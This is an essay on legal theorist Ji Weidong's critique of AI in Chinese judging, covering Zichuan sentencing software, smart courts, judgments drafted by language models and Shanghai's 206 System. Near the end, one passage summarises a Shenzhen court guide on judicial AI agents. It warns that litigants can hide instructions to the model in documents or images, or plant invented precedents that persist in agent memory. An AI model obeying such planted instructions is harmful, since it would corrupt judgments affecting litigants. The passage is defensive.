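# Ji Weidong on artificial intelligence in judging and China's smart courts

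## Sentencing software in Shandong and the case for judicial discretion

Ji Weidong is a Chinese legal theorist who works on legal procedure and the sociology of law. He is University Professor at Shanghai Jiao Tong University and president of its China Institute for Socio-Legal Studies. He published a long essay on the meaning of legal procedure in 1993 and has written about computers in criminal courts since 2006. He thinks computers can help judges search the law, handle files and avoid omissions, but that the judgment itself must stay with the judge. A district court in Shandong province began using software to work out prison sentences in the 2000s, and a national "smart court" programme has since moved much court work online and added artificial intelligence to it.

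In a Chinese criminal case, the police investigate, the prosecutors decide whether to charge and often recommend a sentence, and the court rules on guilt and punishment. How far the recommendation binds the court is disputed. Zhou Guangquan (2020), in *量刑的实践及其未来走向* ("Sentencing Practice and Its Future Direction"), holds that the judge may change the recommended sentence when the defence lawyer raises a reasonable objection. The Supreme People's Court (SPC) issues sentencing guidelines and sets technology policy for the courts below it.

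Judicial discretion is a judge's freedom to choose among lawful outcomes. Chinese law punishes basic theft with up to three years in prison and basic robbery with three to ten, and the judge chooses a term within the range. Under free evaluation of evidence, judges decide by their own reasoned conviction whether the evidence establishes a fact, and no rule fixes in advance how much weight a confession or a witness carries. Due process means that the accused can hear the case against them, answer it before an impartial court and appeal. Explainability, a newer term from computing, is how well someone can say why a system produced a given result. It matters for due process because a defendant can hardly dispute a number that nobody can explain.

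### The Zichuan program

The Shandong court was the Zichuan District Court in the city of Zibo. Liu Yu-Wei and Liou Hann-Rong describe its software in a Taiwanese study, *刑事政策之量刑思辯* ("Reflection and Debate on Criminal Sentencing Policy"). The developers sorted more than 1,300 closed criminal cases into 11 types of crime, including theft, bribery and robbery. For each type they tabulated what the offenders had done and what terms they had received, and these tables became the standard for new cases. In Liu and Liou's example, a man wounded someone with a blade and then turned himself in. When the judge entered "causing injury", the screen showed intentional injury with a term of six months. The judge then entered "voluntary surrender", which brought up a reduction of 1.8 months, leaving 4.2 months. The process took three minutes.

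The judge still had to decide what the evidence proved before entering anything into the program, so free evaluation of evidence remained, at least formally. The program then took over, calculating the prison term from the proven facts.

The program was based on detailed sentencing rules that the court had compiled. According to the English text of Ji (2021), in *The Change of Judicial Power in China*, these rules covered "hundreds" of common crimes. A hundred is more likely, since a 2006 Reuters report reproduced by China Digital Times said the software covered about 100 crimes, from robbery to state security offences, and had helped decide more than 1,500 cases. In the same report, the developer, Qin Ye, spoke of setting "standard terms for any subtle distinctions" between cases of the same crime.

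Accounts of when the sentencing software was introduced differ by two years. Ji gives 2006, as does the Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice in its survey of AI in Chinese criminal justice. Liu and Liou give March 2004, which is right for Zichuan itself. A Beijing company had worked with the Zichuan court on the program since 2003, according to International Business Times' *Justice at the Click of a Mouse in China*, and Ji's own notes cite a Beijing newspaper story about it from 23 May 2004. In 2006, more courts in Shandong were due to adopt the software, and the foreign press took notice.

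Press coverage was unclear about whether the software decided sentences or only advised judges. AFP's *Software Does The Job Quicker For Chinese Judges* (2006) describes the program as "handing down sentences automatically" and, in the next sentence, as providing advice. Ji's case depends entirely on this distinction, and it is hard to establish now which description was right. International Business Times pointed out that committees of judges and Communist Party officials often decide Chinese rulings, so it was unclear how much influence the software had.

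The court defended the program as a restraint on its own judges. Ji cites its president, Wang Jiandong, who said that judges in this rural, mountainous district generally had poor professional training and often abused their discretion, and that software would hold them to a common standard. Some Chinese newspapers called the move a farce that exposed the court's laziness and would do nothing about corruption. Ji is less critical. He grants that the software pushed judges towards standard legal language and thinks the effort deserves a full assessment. But neither Ji nor Liu and Liou compare Zichuan sentences before and after the software was introduced, so the only support they offer for the claim that it restrained judges is the court's own account.

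### Why the idea found a welcome

Before the Zichuan program, two Shanghai scholars won state funding in 1986 for a computer-aided sentencing system, and a team under Zhao Tingguang of Wuhan University built a criminal-law expert system (software that applies hand-written rules to the facts a user enters) in 1993. According to Ji, more than 100 courts, prosecutors' offices and law firms adopted the Wuhan system.

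Ji traces the appeal of sentencing software to China's imperial criminal codes. In his 1993 essay he observed that these codes fixed punishments so closely that they left almost no range for sentencing. He joked that if the ancients had possessed computers, they might have designed software for automatic sentencing. He was arguing that China had fought arbitrary judging with stricter measures than the West, and that these measures suppressed legitimate choice along with wilfulness. Ji regards that choice as the very value of legal procedure. When such software was built a decade later, its popularity did not surprise him.

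He also names public distrust of judges as a more immediate cause. Bribery, miscarriages of justice, erratic sentences and "yin and yang" judgments, where a true and a false version of the same ruling existed side by side, had shaken public confidence. A machine looked neutral by comparison. Zuo Weimin (2010), in *中国量刑程序改革* ("Reforming China's Sentencing Procedure"), confirms part of this but adds that the public objected to rigid sentencing as well as uneven sentencing. Software like Zichuan's addresses uneven sentencing but makes sentencing more rigid.

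*Space of Choice and Judicial Discretion in China* (Ji 2004), written when Ji was a professor at Kobe University in Japan, gives the fuller theory. In it, the picture of rigid codes is only partly right, because imperial magistrates applied the law mechanically in grave cases but flexibly in minor ones, where they had a great deal of discretion. Ji retells a Song dynasty dispute over a broken engagement. The magistrate recites the law (sixty strokes for breaking the promise, a hundred for engaging a daughter twice) but declines to apply it. At hearing after hearing he sends the families away to settle, hinting at prison if they fail. Ji compares him to the Sphinx, who sets riddles and punishes wrong answers. The law opens a "space of choice", but the parties have to guess their way through it, and no one gives a reasoned ruling.

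On this account, the tradition lacked a middle ground between applying rules mechanically and bargaining, in which a judge chooses among lawful outcomes and justifies the choice by interpreting the law. Officials feared that such interpretation would lead to endless argument, so its techniques stayed undeveloped. The Zichuan software is more of a break with the past than Ji's joke suggests, because its worked example is a six-month wounding case, the sort of lesser matter in which the old magistrates had been flexible.

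### Ji's objections

Ji's first objection to the software is that anyone who builds it must assume what he calls pure legal positivism, the view that the law consists only of the enacted rules. A program can run a syllogism (whoever does X receives Y, this person did X) and measure how closely a new case resembles stored ones. According to Ji, it leaves out whatever judges draw from outside the text, such as natural justice, the protection of rights, the balancing of interests, or the idea that preventing crime matters more than punishing it. He concedes that the program suppresses a judge's whims, but argues that it suppresses these considerations too.

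A closely related problem is that of meta-rules, the rules that decide which of several applicable rules or values takes priority. A defendant's record may call for severity while a confession calls for leniency. The Zichuan program could add and subtract months for each, but those amounts already reflect someone's decision about how the two compare. Ji thinks software cannot properly represent the rules behind that decision, though Ji's own *人工智能时代的法律议论* ("Legal Argumentation in the Age of Artificial Intelligence") proposes giving values numerical weights.

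His next objection is that standardised entries leave out the local setting and the meaning that people there attach to an act. They also cannot capture a judge's tacit knowledge, the skill that comes from experience and is hard to put into words. Pan Yonglu, an official of Shanghai's High Court, makes much the same point in *人工智能介入司法领域路径分析* ("Paths for Artificial Intelligence into the Judicial Field", 2018) and concludes that AI should remain a tool for judges.

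Suppose two men each steal 8,000 yuan in cash. Neither has a record, neither used force or broke in, and both confess. One took the money from the desk of a foreman who had withheld his wages for four months. The other took it from a neighbour who had lent him her key so he could check on her sick mother. A program with fields for offence, amount, method, record and confession would give both men the same sentence. Most people would want the sentences to differ, and the statutory range allows it.

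A programmer could add a field for the victim's fault, which would separate these two cases. Someone would still have to decide whether withheld wages count as fault and how many months to take off the sentence for them, and the next pair of thefts may differ in some way that the new list omits. The example is therefore an argument against relying on any fixed list of facts, but a much weaker one against a system that reads the whole case file, which present-day language models can do and the Zichuan program did not.

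Ji then argues that Chinese law is unsuitable for computer processing. Statutes are terse and use terms inconsistently; even a plain duty is sometimes written as "should" and sometimes as "must". Important words like "reasonable" are left undefined, and local and departmental regulations contradict one another. (The English text says "suitable for computer processing", but the argument requires "unsuitable", and the slip is almost certainly the translator's.) Ji fears that a program would keep the law in this condition. Judges learn to interpret unclear rules by arguing over them in court, and if a machine fixes the form of those arguments, neither the judges nor the law will improve.

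The last objection is practical. China's database of legal knowledge was incomplete, and there was little Chinese research on legal reasoning, which the software needed at its core. A program built on a few formalised provisions could get stuck in loops or search fruitlessly. Separate databases would conflict, every change in the law would require an update, and one missed redefinition could spread errors through the network. All of this would be expensive to build and maintain.

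The practical objection applies to expert systems, in which people write each rule by hand, and is much weaker against models that learn from text. The objection about vague statutes has weakened for the same reason, but the worry about judges losing practice has not. The point about meta-rules is strongest when read as a question of authority. Even if a machine can rank two values, someone with the right to choose the ranking must have chosen it.

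Ji "strongly" supports judges using the software within limits, to shorten searches and avoid oversights. He sees a problem when a court requires judges to base their decisions on it or lets it generate the judgment.

### The American comparison

An obvious defence of Zichuan was that the United States had done something similar. In 1984 Congress passed the Sentencing Reform Act, which set up a commission to write the Federal Sentencing Guidelines. The guidelines use a table that gives a sentencing range in months, based on the seriousness of the offence and the defendant's criminal record.

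Ji thinks the analogy is mistaken. He describes the Guidelines as close to a technical manual for using discretion. They put into writing what courts had previously done by informal custom, and they include open policy considerations, such as priority for compensating victims and a list of factors that raise or lower penalties for corporate crime. Courts can also review them against the constitution. Liu and Liou put the difference more bluntly, saying that a machine judges people in Zichuan, whereas human beings still do so in America.

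Both accounts overstate the contrast. The Supreme Court made the Guidelines advisory in January 2005. Before then, federal judges had to sentence within the range except in limited circumstances, and many complained of the rigidity that Ji finds in software. Ji's description fits the advisory Guidelines much better than the mandatory ones. A judge's discretion depends on the power to depart from the table or program. A binding printed table restricts discretion as much as a program does, and a program restricts it no more than an advisory table if the judge may overrule it by giving reasons that a higher court can examine.

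### How much depends on the judge

Yu Ping (2008), in *Sentencing and computation of punishment*, supports Ji with a different argument. Yu argues that a sentence expresses society's final evaluation of the offender and the crime, and that courts must reach it through a process open to many factors. In Yu's view, computing a term of months confuses the result with that process. Yu agrees that Chinese sentencing was opaque and uneven, partly because courts dealt with it in the hearing on guilt, and proposes a separate sentencing stage. Zuo is sceptical of procedural remedies, arguing that experiments with adversarial sentencing hearings had achieved little and that the fault lay mainly in the substance of the law. The SPC addressed both substance and procedure in 2007, when it told courts to draw up sentencing guidelines and to make sentencing procedure relatively independent.

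Neither Ji nor Yu measures how erratic judges are, and the case for software depends on that. Wu Yuhao (2021), in *量刑自由裁量权的边界* ("The Boundaries of Sentencing Discretion"), supplies figures for Beijing. Wu collected 47,655 sentences that 340 presiding judges in the city's basic-level courts had passed between 2014 and 2020, for theft, fraud, intentional injury, robbery and traffic offences. A multilevel model then split the variation in prison terms into a part between judges and a part between the cases of the same judge. The share that goes with the judge is

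ρ = between-judge variance ÷ (between-judge variance + within-judge variance).

For theft this is 18.08 ÷ (18.08 + 214.20), or 7.8%.

| Offence | Share of variation between judges | Typical gap between a judge and the average |
|---|---|---|
| Theft | 7.8% | 4.3 months |
| Fraud | 6.1% | 11.2 months |
| Intentional injury | 11.3% | 4.8 months |
| Robbery | 7.0% | 10.3 months |
| Traffic offences | 5.3% | 2.8 months |

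The right-hand column gives the square root of Wu's between-judge variance, in months, because the percentages are easy to misread. A 10% share of the variance does not mean a 10% change in the sentence, although Wu illustrates it with a three-year sentence that shifts by about four months. Measured in months, the differences between judges are modest for theft and serious for fraud. Some of these differences may come from the cases each judge receives, since Chinese courts assign cases at random only as a general rule, and judges with more serious cases will look harsher.

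Wu also compared each judge with colleagues after controlling for the recorded facts of the case, including the victim's fault. Most judges were close to the norm. Between 6% and 9%, depending on the offence, were more than two standard deviations from it, and more of these outliers were harsh than lenient. Chance must account for some of them, because the average judge in the robbery sample had only 11 cases. Chance is a less likely explanation for the five judges who deviated by at least one standard deviation in four or more of the five offences.

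Wu concludes that courts should use statistics to find outlier judges and leave other judges' discretion alone. That fits Ji's position better than Wang Jiandong's, because a program that sets every sentence constrains hundreds of judges to correct a few. But it doesn't refute Wang Jiandong, because Beijing between 2014 and 2020 had national guidelines and presumably better-trained judges than a poor district in 2004. The district had no such guidelines, and its judges may well have been as erratic as their president said.

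Uniform sentences can still be unjust. Wang Yijue (2025), in *论人工智能时代量刑规范化的实体进路* ("A Substantive Approach to Standardising Sentencing in the Age of Artificial Intelligence"), distinguishes precision from justice. Let μ be the average sentence that courts now give for an offence and Ω the sentence that a sound theory of punishment would support. A prediction system trained on past judgments narrows the spread of sentences around μ but does not move μ towards Ω. If courts have been too harsh, the system makes their sentences more consistently harsh. Wang's example is England after the 2011 riots, when courts passed heavier sentences as a deterrent. A model trained on those cases would produce similarly severe sentences in calmer times.

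The deeper difficulty is that punishment has several aims. Retribution is about what the offender deserves for a past act, while deterrence, rehabilitation and incapacitation are meant to prevent future crimes, and the same facts can lead to different terms depending on which aim comes first. A program's weights rank these aims, whether or not its developers realise it. This is a sharper form of Ji's problem of meta-rules, and Wang thinks it remains in tools built on recent models such as DeepSeek-R1, because they still generalise from past judgments. Publishing the code would not help much. Wang cites research in which defendants' sense of fairness depended on whether the judge explained the sentence, even when the algorithm behind the advice was opaque.

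Official policy is now in line with Ji's view. In 2022 the SPC issued a document limiting AI to assisting in judging, which the Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice lists as the main guidance still in force in August 2025. Yet Luo (2026), in *Algorithmic Control and Judicial Conformity*, describes court systems that help to draft opinions and can also suggest sentences, as Zichuan's software did. A more cautious design shows judges how colleagues decided similar cases and leaves the sentence to them. Cai Xilei (2023), in *量刑信息系统建构的域外经验与中国方案* ("Sentencing Information Systems: Foreign Experience and a Chinese Plan"), recommends this design as a supplement to guidelines and reports that it made sentencing more consistent abroad. Wang gives a less encouraging account of the early trials in Canada, Australia and Scotland, where judges preferred guidance from appeal courts and the systems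 fell out of use.

Wang would let machines start by estimating the punishment that the offence itself deserves. The judge would assess how dangerous the offender is and could depart from the estimate. The reasoning is that assessing the seriousness of a past act involves fewer subjective judgments than forecasting what a person will do. The two thefts of 8,000 yuan suggest otherwise. The withheld wages and the borrowed key do little to predict whether either man will steal again, but they affect how much blame each deserves, which is the part Wang would give to the machine first.

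## Smart courts and judgments drafted by machine

The Zichuan program calculated one number in a criminal case. Over the next decade, Chinese courts began using computers in almost every other part of their work, and some used software to write judgments. Ji responded with *The Change of Judicial Power*, published in Chinese in 2018 and in English in 2021.

### What the courts built

In a 1999 reform plan, the SPC told courts to use computers for trial records, case files and statistics by the end of 2001. In Ji's reading, the plan was meant to help judges and lawyers get case materials, let court managers follow cases, and open hearings to the public through live broadcasts. The term "smart court" dates from 2016 and does not refer to a single design. Papagianneas (2024), in *Smart courts, smart justice?*, uses it for any court where most or all stages of a case can take place online and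 software does some of the work.

Ji's examples of smart courts include a wide range of systems. In 2012 the Shanghai No. 2 Intermediate Court launched C2J, a system to help judges. Its 35 subsystems included trial support, analysis of judgments and a mobile app, and judges could use it to hold hearings remotely. The Shanghai High Court built a larger data system with a central database and 133 applications, and opened a telephone line for litigants, lawyers and the public. At the end of 2016 the Beijing High Court launched a system that became known as the "robot judge". The nickname overstated the system's role. Zheng Xi's *科技企业参与人工智能司法应用及其规制* ("Technology Companies in Judicial AI and Their Regulation", 2025) lists it among tools that help judges handle cases.

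Ji also describes an inspection in June 2017, when the Communist Party commission that oversees the police, prosecutors and courts sent more than a dozen scholars and other experts to Shanghai, Nanjing and Guiyang to study pilot reforms of judicial institutions. But their hosts mostly showed them technology: electronic presentation of evidence, speech recognition in hearings, robot lawyers, and "data cages" to limit judges' discretion. Ji came to think that courts were turning into workshops, with judges on an assembly line. One of the Chinese scholars whom Papagianneas reviews similarly worried that officials would treat every problem of judicial reform as a technical one. Handling cases faster does not settle who may overrule a judge, for example.

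### How a draft becomes a decision

Ji has no quarrel with most of this, since caseloads were growing by more than 10% a year. His objection begins where software writes the judgment. (The English text sometimes has "sentence" here, but the context shows that he means the whole judgment.)

Officially, the draft is only a reference text, which the judge reviews and corrects. But Ji thinks judges will sooner or later rely heavily on it, because they have too many cases, the law sets rigid deadlines for finishing them, and people fall into habits. The pressure has not eased since he wrote. In its annual work report, the Supreme People's Court (2026) counted 37.5 million trial and enforcement cases in 2025, and first-instance cases rose by 10.1%.

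Suppose a judge has twenty loan disputes to finish in a week and software drafts each judgment in minutes. Nineteen drafts are fine, but the last orders repayment of the sum on the contract without addressing the borrower's testimony that a third of it was unpaid interest the lender had added to the principal. To find that mistake, the judge has to go back to the file, which takes most of the time the draft saved. A judge who skims all twenty will be right nineteen times and will seldom learn about the other one. Even a diligent judge could therefore fall into the habit Ji fears if the drafts are usually good.

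If a judge adopts a judgment drafted by software, the company behind the software has helped to decide the case. Ji describes this as a dual structure, in which judge and data company decide together with no clear boundary between their powers. If the judgment is wrong, the judge can blame the software, and the company can reply that it never had authority to judge. Zheng, writing after the release of ChatGPT, agrees that technology companies, which also process the courts' data and control their programs, have in substance become participants in judging.

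Ji calls big data and AI the "guillotine" of court debate. Parties argue in court because argument might change the result, and arguing has little point if the result depends on software that is already fixed. He expects appeals to lose force too, presumably because a higher court that consults the same system will tend to get the same answer. He calls the end state algorithmic dictatorship, meaning that software in effect settles the outcome and debate, appeal and discretion have little force.

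Appeal statistics can't yet confirm or refute this. Second-instance cases fell by 2.4% in 2025 while first-instance cases rose, and the SPC takes this as a sign that trial courts are resolving more disputes properly. But appeals would also fall if litigants had stopped expecting anything from them.

Ji's deeper concern is about what entitles judges to their power. Judges have independence, security in office and the final word. He thinks these privileges are justified because courts select judges strictly, hear cases in public, test every claim in debate, give reasons and allow review. A judge who signs a judgment drafted by a machine keeps these privileges without much of their justification.

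This is the best part of the article, but it describes an ideal court more than a Chinese one. Ji's list includes a third level of review, whereas an ordinary Chinese case ends after one appeal. Chinese judges also often shared their decisions with a committee or Party officials already, so drafting software is only one more influence. It may still make matters worse, because someone can at least question the officials on a committee.

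### Bad data and the paradox of objectivity

Drafting software can turn the mistakes in past judgments into a standard, as can the sentencing models that Wang Yijue criticises. Ji adds that courts develop the law by recognising new rights in particular cases, and a system that steers judges towards past decisions will discourage this. Papagianneas cites research on Chinese divorce cases in which pressure for efficiency perpetuated discriminatory outcomes. Software trained on those judgments would have no way to detect that heavy caseloads had shaped them.

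The records were poor. Ji cites a 2015 survey by the Shanghai No. 1 Intermediate Court, in which 43% of judges said that data collection was badly targeted and had not kept up with new law. Half said the system required too many items, some of which nobody used afterwards, and 62% said the entries were not accurate enough. Ji also says that some courts falsified data to improve their performance figures, though he gives no example or estimate. The SPC has since acknowledged that local courts had built separate systems that could not share data, and it is moving them all onto one national platform. That should make the records more uniform but does less for their accuracy, and a mistake in a shared system would affect every court at once.

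In his 2019 article on legal argumentation, Ji restates the danger as a paradox, referring readers to the historian Yuval Noah Harari and the political scientist Gao Qiqi. Courts bring in AI to keep subjective preferences out of their decisions. But the algorithm fixes much of the reasoning in advance and narrows what the parties can argue about, so it tends to drive out interpretation and argument as well. The result is a black box, a system whose workings the people it affects cannot inspect. Judging has then jumped, in Ji's words, from absolute objectivism to absolute subjectivism. He doesn't explain this last step, but presumably the choices built into the program, like the month values at Zichuan, now govern cases without anyone having to defend them.

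"Absolute" is too strong, because an auditor can give an opaque system the same case file twice, changing only the defendant's home province, and compare the results. That is much harder with a sitting judge, whose mind is also opaque. But the auditor needs access to the system, which a defendant does not normally have, and a judge has to give public reasons that a higher court can reject. The paradox is a good argument against secret systems but a weaker one against systems that outsiders can test.

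The 2018 article contains another tension. Ji begins by saying that the singularity, the point at which AI surpasses human intelligence, is near. He later maintains that even AI capable of deep learning (the training of large networks on data) could hardly reach fair and convincing judgments where facts are difficult and human relationships complicated. If AI will soon surpass human intelligence, it is hard to see why family disputes would remain beyond its ability for long. Ji gives little support for the limit he places on AI. In a footnote, he recalls a discussion at Microsoft's headquarters in October 2017, where everyone agreed that robot judges were impossible in the foreseeable future because judging requires an understanding of people's minds.

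In *加速主義* ("Accelerationism", 2026), an essay on AI governance, Ji presents the limits of computation as the subject of a long dispute between humanists such as Descartes and believers in universal computation such as Leibniz. The objection to machine-made judgments can hold whichever side is right. A machine could understand a case better than any judge and still lack the authority to decide it, if that authority comes from a public hearing and from someone who answers for the result.

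### Friendlier accounts

Many Chinese scholars were more hopeful. Ma Changshan (2020), in *司法人工智能的重塑效应及其限度* ("The Reshaping Effects of Judicial AI and Their Limits"), starts from Kafka's parable of a man who reaches the door of the law but never gets through. Ma thinks judicial AI turns legal rules into code and decisions into models, makes court services more effective, and is moving courts from "approaching justice" to "visible justice". He accepts that perfect objectivity is out of reach, and that in hard cases AI can promote formal justice but will struggle to deliver substantive justice.

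Ma and Ji therefore agree about hard cases but differ over whether courts can manage the risks while continuing to expand the technology, as Ma believes. They also focus on different parts of the process. A litigant who can follow a case online sees far more of the procedure than before but may still see nothing of how a program weighed the evidence.

The public's experience gives Ma some support. For *How Will Technology Change the Face of Chinese Justice?*, Chen and Li (2020) surveyed about 1,000 Chinese internet users and interviewed more than 100 people seeking legal aid, according to Judicature International's *How Technology is Changing Justice in China*. Chen and Li conclude that the technology helps courts with backlogs and gives litigants cheaper options. These are real benefits, and Ji's article gives them little space. But while respondents like these can judge cost and convenience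 well, they are poorly placed to know whether a judge relied on a machine's draft.

Papagianneas reviewed 55 Chinese articles on smart courts, nearly all from 2018 and 2019, and found general agreement that the technology makes courts more efficient. Opinion was more divided on consistency, because some authors saw discretion as the essence of justice. Only six of the articles included a case study, a survey or court visits, so the optimists had little more evidence than Ji did.

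Zuo Weimin thought both camps were premature. In *热与冷* ("Hot and Cold", 2019), he argues that legal AI was hot in Chinese policy and scholarship but cold in practice, partly because the data and technology were not good enough. If he was right, the tools did not yet work well enough for judges to depend on them when Ji warned against such dependence in 2018.

### Language models reach the bench

Large language models such as ChatGPT, which learn from huge amounts of text and can write fluently, removed much of that technical obstacle. Courts in Shenzhen began working with them in 2023. China Daily (2025) reported that the Shenzhen system assists with case filing, document review, hearings and drafting, and that it has cut the time needed to prepare a document from an hour to under five minutes. In September 2024 a district court in Zhuhai launched a platform whose model was, according to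 Zheng, the first in the country developed and trained by a basic-level court.

The Shenzhen figure shows how attractive drafting software is to a busy court. It does not measure how long judges spend checking the text or how much of it they change, and both are needed to test Ji's prediction.

Liu and Li (2024) examined how judges and language models work together. They found that the judge decides the case first, the model then writes reasons for that decision, and the judge revises them. Liu and Li expect this pattern to last however good the models become, because the judge remains responsible. Ji had not considered this order of work, which partly answers him because the machine does not propose the outcome.

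But it creates a different problem, because judges sometimes discover that they are wrong while writing out their reasons. Suppose the judge in the loan dispute has decided that the borrower invented the story about interest. A judge writing by hand has to explain why the bank records show a smaller transfer than the contract does, and may change course on finding no explanation. A model asked to justify the decision will produce a plausible explanation. Liu and Li argue from behavioural research that such explanations can reinforce a judge's prior beliefs and amplify errors. Their experiment with real judges gave mixed results, so the effect is plausible but unproven.

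Fluent reasons also do not answer the black-box objection. A model can write a persuasive paragraph for either side of a case, and that paragraph may not describe how the model reached its answer. If the judge decided the case before the model drafted the reasons, they may not describe how the judge reached the decision either.

In May 2026 the Shenzhen Intermediate Court and three research partners, including the University of Hong Kong's law faculty, published *司法领域智能体技术应用指南* ("Guide to the Use of Agent Technology in the Judicial Field"). Agents are programs that plan and carry out tasks of several steps. The first risk in the guide is that judges delegate too much, for instance by telling an agent to "generate the judgment" and skipping the findings of fact and the legal reasoning. The drafters warn that this could produce an automated chain of adjudication and leave judges responsible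 in name only, but they report no case in which this has happened. Ji feared something very close to this, and the warning comes from a court that built such a system.

They also describe a threat that Ji did not foresee. A party can hide instructions to the model in a document or a scanned image, or submit statutes and precedents that another AI invented. If the agent has long-term memory, a planted error may carry over into later cases. The guide therefore requires courts, in principle, to extract litigation material into structured form before giving it to an agent.

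This precaution weakens the best reply to Ji's complaint about standardised entries, which is that a modern system can read the whole file, including details such as the withheld wages and the borrowed key. If the system receives only extracted information, somebody has to decide what to extract, and the omissions that troubled Ji at Zichuan can return.

### Who answers, and to whom

Ji's first safeguard is that AI should only assist judges. He wanted lawmakers to use the revisions of the court organisation law and the judges' law, then under way, to state clearly who decides a case. The law should also define the rights and duties of judicial assistants and settle the position of data departments, computer engineers and the private contractors to whom courts outsource their information work. Judges, he thought, should keep enough discretion to weigh a case as a whole and decide it. He also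 wanted courts to preserve procedure, debate and consensus as they adopt AI, and to strengthen them if possible.

Ji's proposals become vaguer as they go on. A statute can name the decision-maker, but protecting debate is harder, and on this Ji mostly asks questions, such as how to stop AI from narrowing the space for legal discussion. He proposes no duty to tell the parties that software drafted a judgment, no right to an explanation of what the software did and no remedy for anyone it harms. He notes that software can record every step of a case, which might help with accountability, but does not say who should see the record. These gaps are surprising for a theorist of procedure. Ma is more explicit about remedies, calling for means of redress against algorithmic decisions as well as regulation of them.

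The SPC's *Opinions on Regulating and Strengthening the Applications of Artificial Intelligence* (2022) shares Ji's main principle. Under Article 5, AI's results are for reference only, however far the technology advances, and the human decision-maker is responsible. Yet Article 8 tells courts to support software that generates legal documents. The SPC thus relies on a distinction between a reference text and a decision, which Ji expected to break down under pressure of work, and it sets no rule on how a judge must review a draft. Its 2026 work report repeats that only judges can bear judicial responsibility. Caixin's *Two Sessions* (2026) described this as a red line, but the SPC gave it only one sentence.

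The Shenzhen guide is stricter about method. It requires systems to intercept requests for a suggested ruling or a "one-click" conclusion, and to make the judge confirm every key step before the agent continues. Agents may use only approved tools, and the system must log everything they do. This is the most direct answer so far to Ji's worry about habit, because the software itself requires the judge to take part. But judges can still confirm steps out of habit, and the guide is not binding law.

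Contractors remain a weak point. The Supreme People's Court's opinion provides for ethics councils and security assessments, and the Shenzhen guide makes the technical and trial departments jointly responsible for approving tools. But in 2025 Zheng still saw a need to distinguish public from private roles and to limit and supervise companies' participation, which suggests that the duties Ji asked for in 2018 were not yet in place.

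Litigants have gained the least. Article 6 of the opinion requires that the relevant authorities be able to examine systems in a form they can interpret, test and verify. It also requires a plain account of what a product can and cannot do whenever someone uses it. Article 5 lets users decline AI assistance or stop using it. Neither article clearly entitles a defendant to learn that software drafted the judgment, to see what the judge changed or to challenge the program on appeal. The Shenzhen guide adds nothing on these points. In September 2026 the SPC issued national guidance on disputes involving AI, but the lawyer Sarah Zhao explains that it concerns matters such as liability for harm that AI causes.

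According to the Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice, the Xiamen Maritime Court ruled in 2025 that lawyers in civil proceedings must fully disclose their use of AI, and then issued guidelines for everyone who takes part in litigation. Neither the SPC's opinion nor the Shenzhen guide requires judges to make the same disclosure to those participants.

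## Shanghai's AI-assisted criminal case system

Shanghai's police start using the 206 System when they open a file, and prosecutors and judges then use it on the same case. The Zichuan program and the drafting tools are used only once a case has reached the court.

Cui Yadong led the project as president of the Shanghai High Court. *"Artificial Intelligence" Makes Judicature More Just, Efficient and Authoritative* (Cui, 2017) dates the project to 6 February 2017, which gave it its name. That day, the head of the Party's commission for the police, prosecutors and courts visited the High Court and gave it the task. The commission wanted software for a "trial-centred" reform, a national policy meant to have cases decided by the court hearing rather than the police file. The reform was also a response to wrongful convictions. According to the Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice, official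 reports on the launch blamed these on weak or illegal evidence, poor examination of evidence and differences between the officials who handle cases.

The court built the system with the city's police and prosecutors and with iFlytek, a Chinese AI company. The team included more than 400 officials and more than 300 iFlytek staff, according to *China uses AI assistive tech on court trial for first time* (Jiang, 2019).

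### Checklists and databases

By the end of June 2017 the databases held 16.95 million records, including about 16 million judgments, 948,384 legal provisions, 9,012 cases in a separate case library, and 638 working rules of the police, prosecutors and courts. Judgments mostly report the evidence that a court accepted and say little about how evidence goes wrong, so the databases are less useful than their size suggests. The developers reportedly had an early sample of 591 homicide cases.

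The core of the system is a set of checklists of the evidence each offence requires. The developers started with 18 offences and by October 2017 had finished checklists for seven, with 1,039 separate standards for reviewing evidence. Jiang reports that by January 2019 there were guides for 102 common types of case. The requirements differ by stage, so the police need less evidence to open a case than a court needs to convict.

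Cui partly anticipates Ji's charge that such software presupposes pure legal positivism. He accepts that treating law as pure logic is too mechanical, but thinks that relying on judges' experience gives them too much freedom. His compromise is "open texture", meaning that rules have a clear core and uncertain edges. Software can apply rules directly to easy questions. For hard ones, it should form a provisional answer from the rules, the parties' statements and common sense, then check it against past cases. This model is more sophisticated than Zichuan's, but someone still has to decide which questions are easy.

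A trial run began on 3 May 2017 in 25 courts, prosecutors' offices and police units, and covered homicide, theft, telecom fraud and illegal deposit-taking. By the end of October they had entered 65 cases with 20,192 items of evidence, and the software had found 48 flaws, about one for every 420 items. Cui doesn't say how many flaws it missed, how many of its warnings were mistaken, or whether any of the 48 changed the result of a case.

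### One case from police station to courtroom

Suppose a woman reports that jewellery has disappeared from her flat, and the police suspect her former lodger. Cui, researchers or the press describe each system function used in this invented case.

The investigating officer enters the case as a theft and receives a checklist, which might include the owner's statement, a record of the scene and a valuation of the jewellery. The officer uploads the documents without the valuation, and the software converts the scans into text and extracts the important facts. The lodger has confessed twice, saying first that he used an old key at nine in the evening and then that he climbed through a window after midnight. In *Shanghai uses artificial intelligence system to streamline justice*, the legal scholar Ma Changshan told Wang Qi (2019) that the system picks out details such as time, place and conduct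 and can instantly detect contradictions between a suspect's statements. The officer therefore gets one warning about the confessions and another about the missing valuation.

The prosecutor receives the same file electronically. The software checks whether the conditions for arrest are met, assesses the danger of releasing the suspect, finds similar cases and then suggests a sentence. Wu and Lin report in *When Algorithms Meet Justice* that the software considers more than 50 variables, from the suspect's employment history to whether the victim has forgiven him. According to the Oxford Institute, the training data include the statutory punishment range, the benchmark for the offence and the sentence the court imposed.

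The system's predicted sentence may affect a case before any judge sees it. In 87% of Chinese criminal cases, the defendant now receives leniency for admitting guilt and accepting punishment. Prosecutors may show defendants the prediction during plea negotiations. In Wu and Lin's illustration, a prosecutor tells a defendant that the AI predicts three to five years and offers to recommend the lower end in return for a guilty plea.

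If the lodger's case goes to a hearing, the system can display the evidence there. Shanghai No. 2 Intermediate Court first used it this way on 23 January 2019, in a trial for robbery and murder. Everyone present, including the public gallery, had a screen. When the judge, prosecutor or defender asked for an item, such as the surveillance video from a building entrance or the defendant's psychiatric report, the system displayed it on the screens. It also produced a transcript that distinguished questioner from respondent. The court's president, who presided over the trial, said the system would help prevent wrongful convictions.

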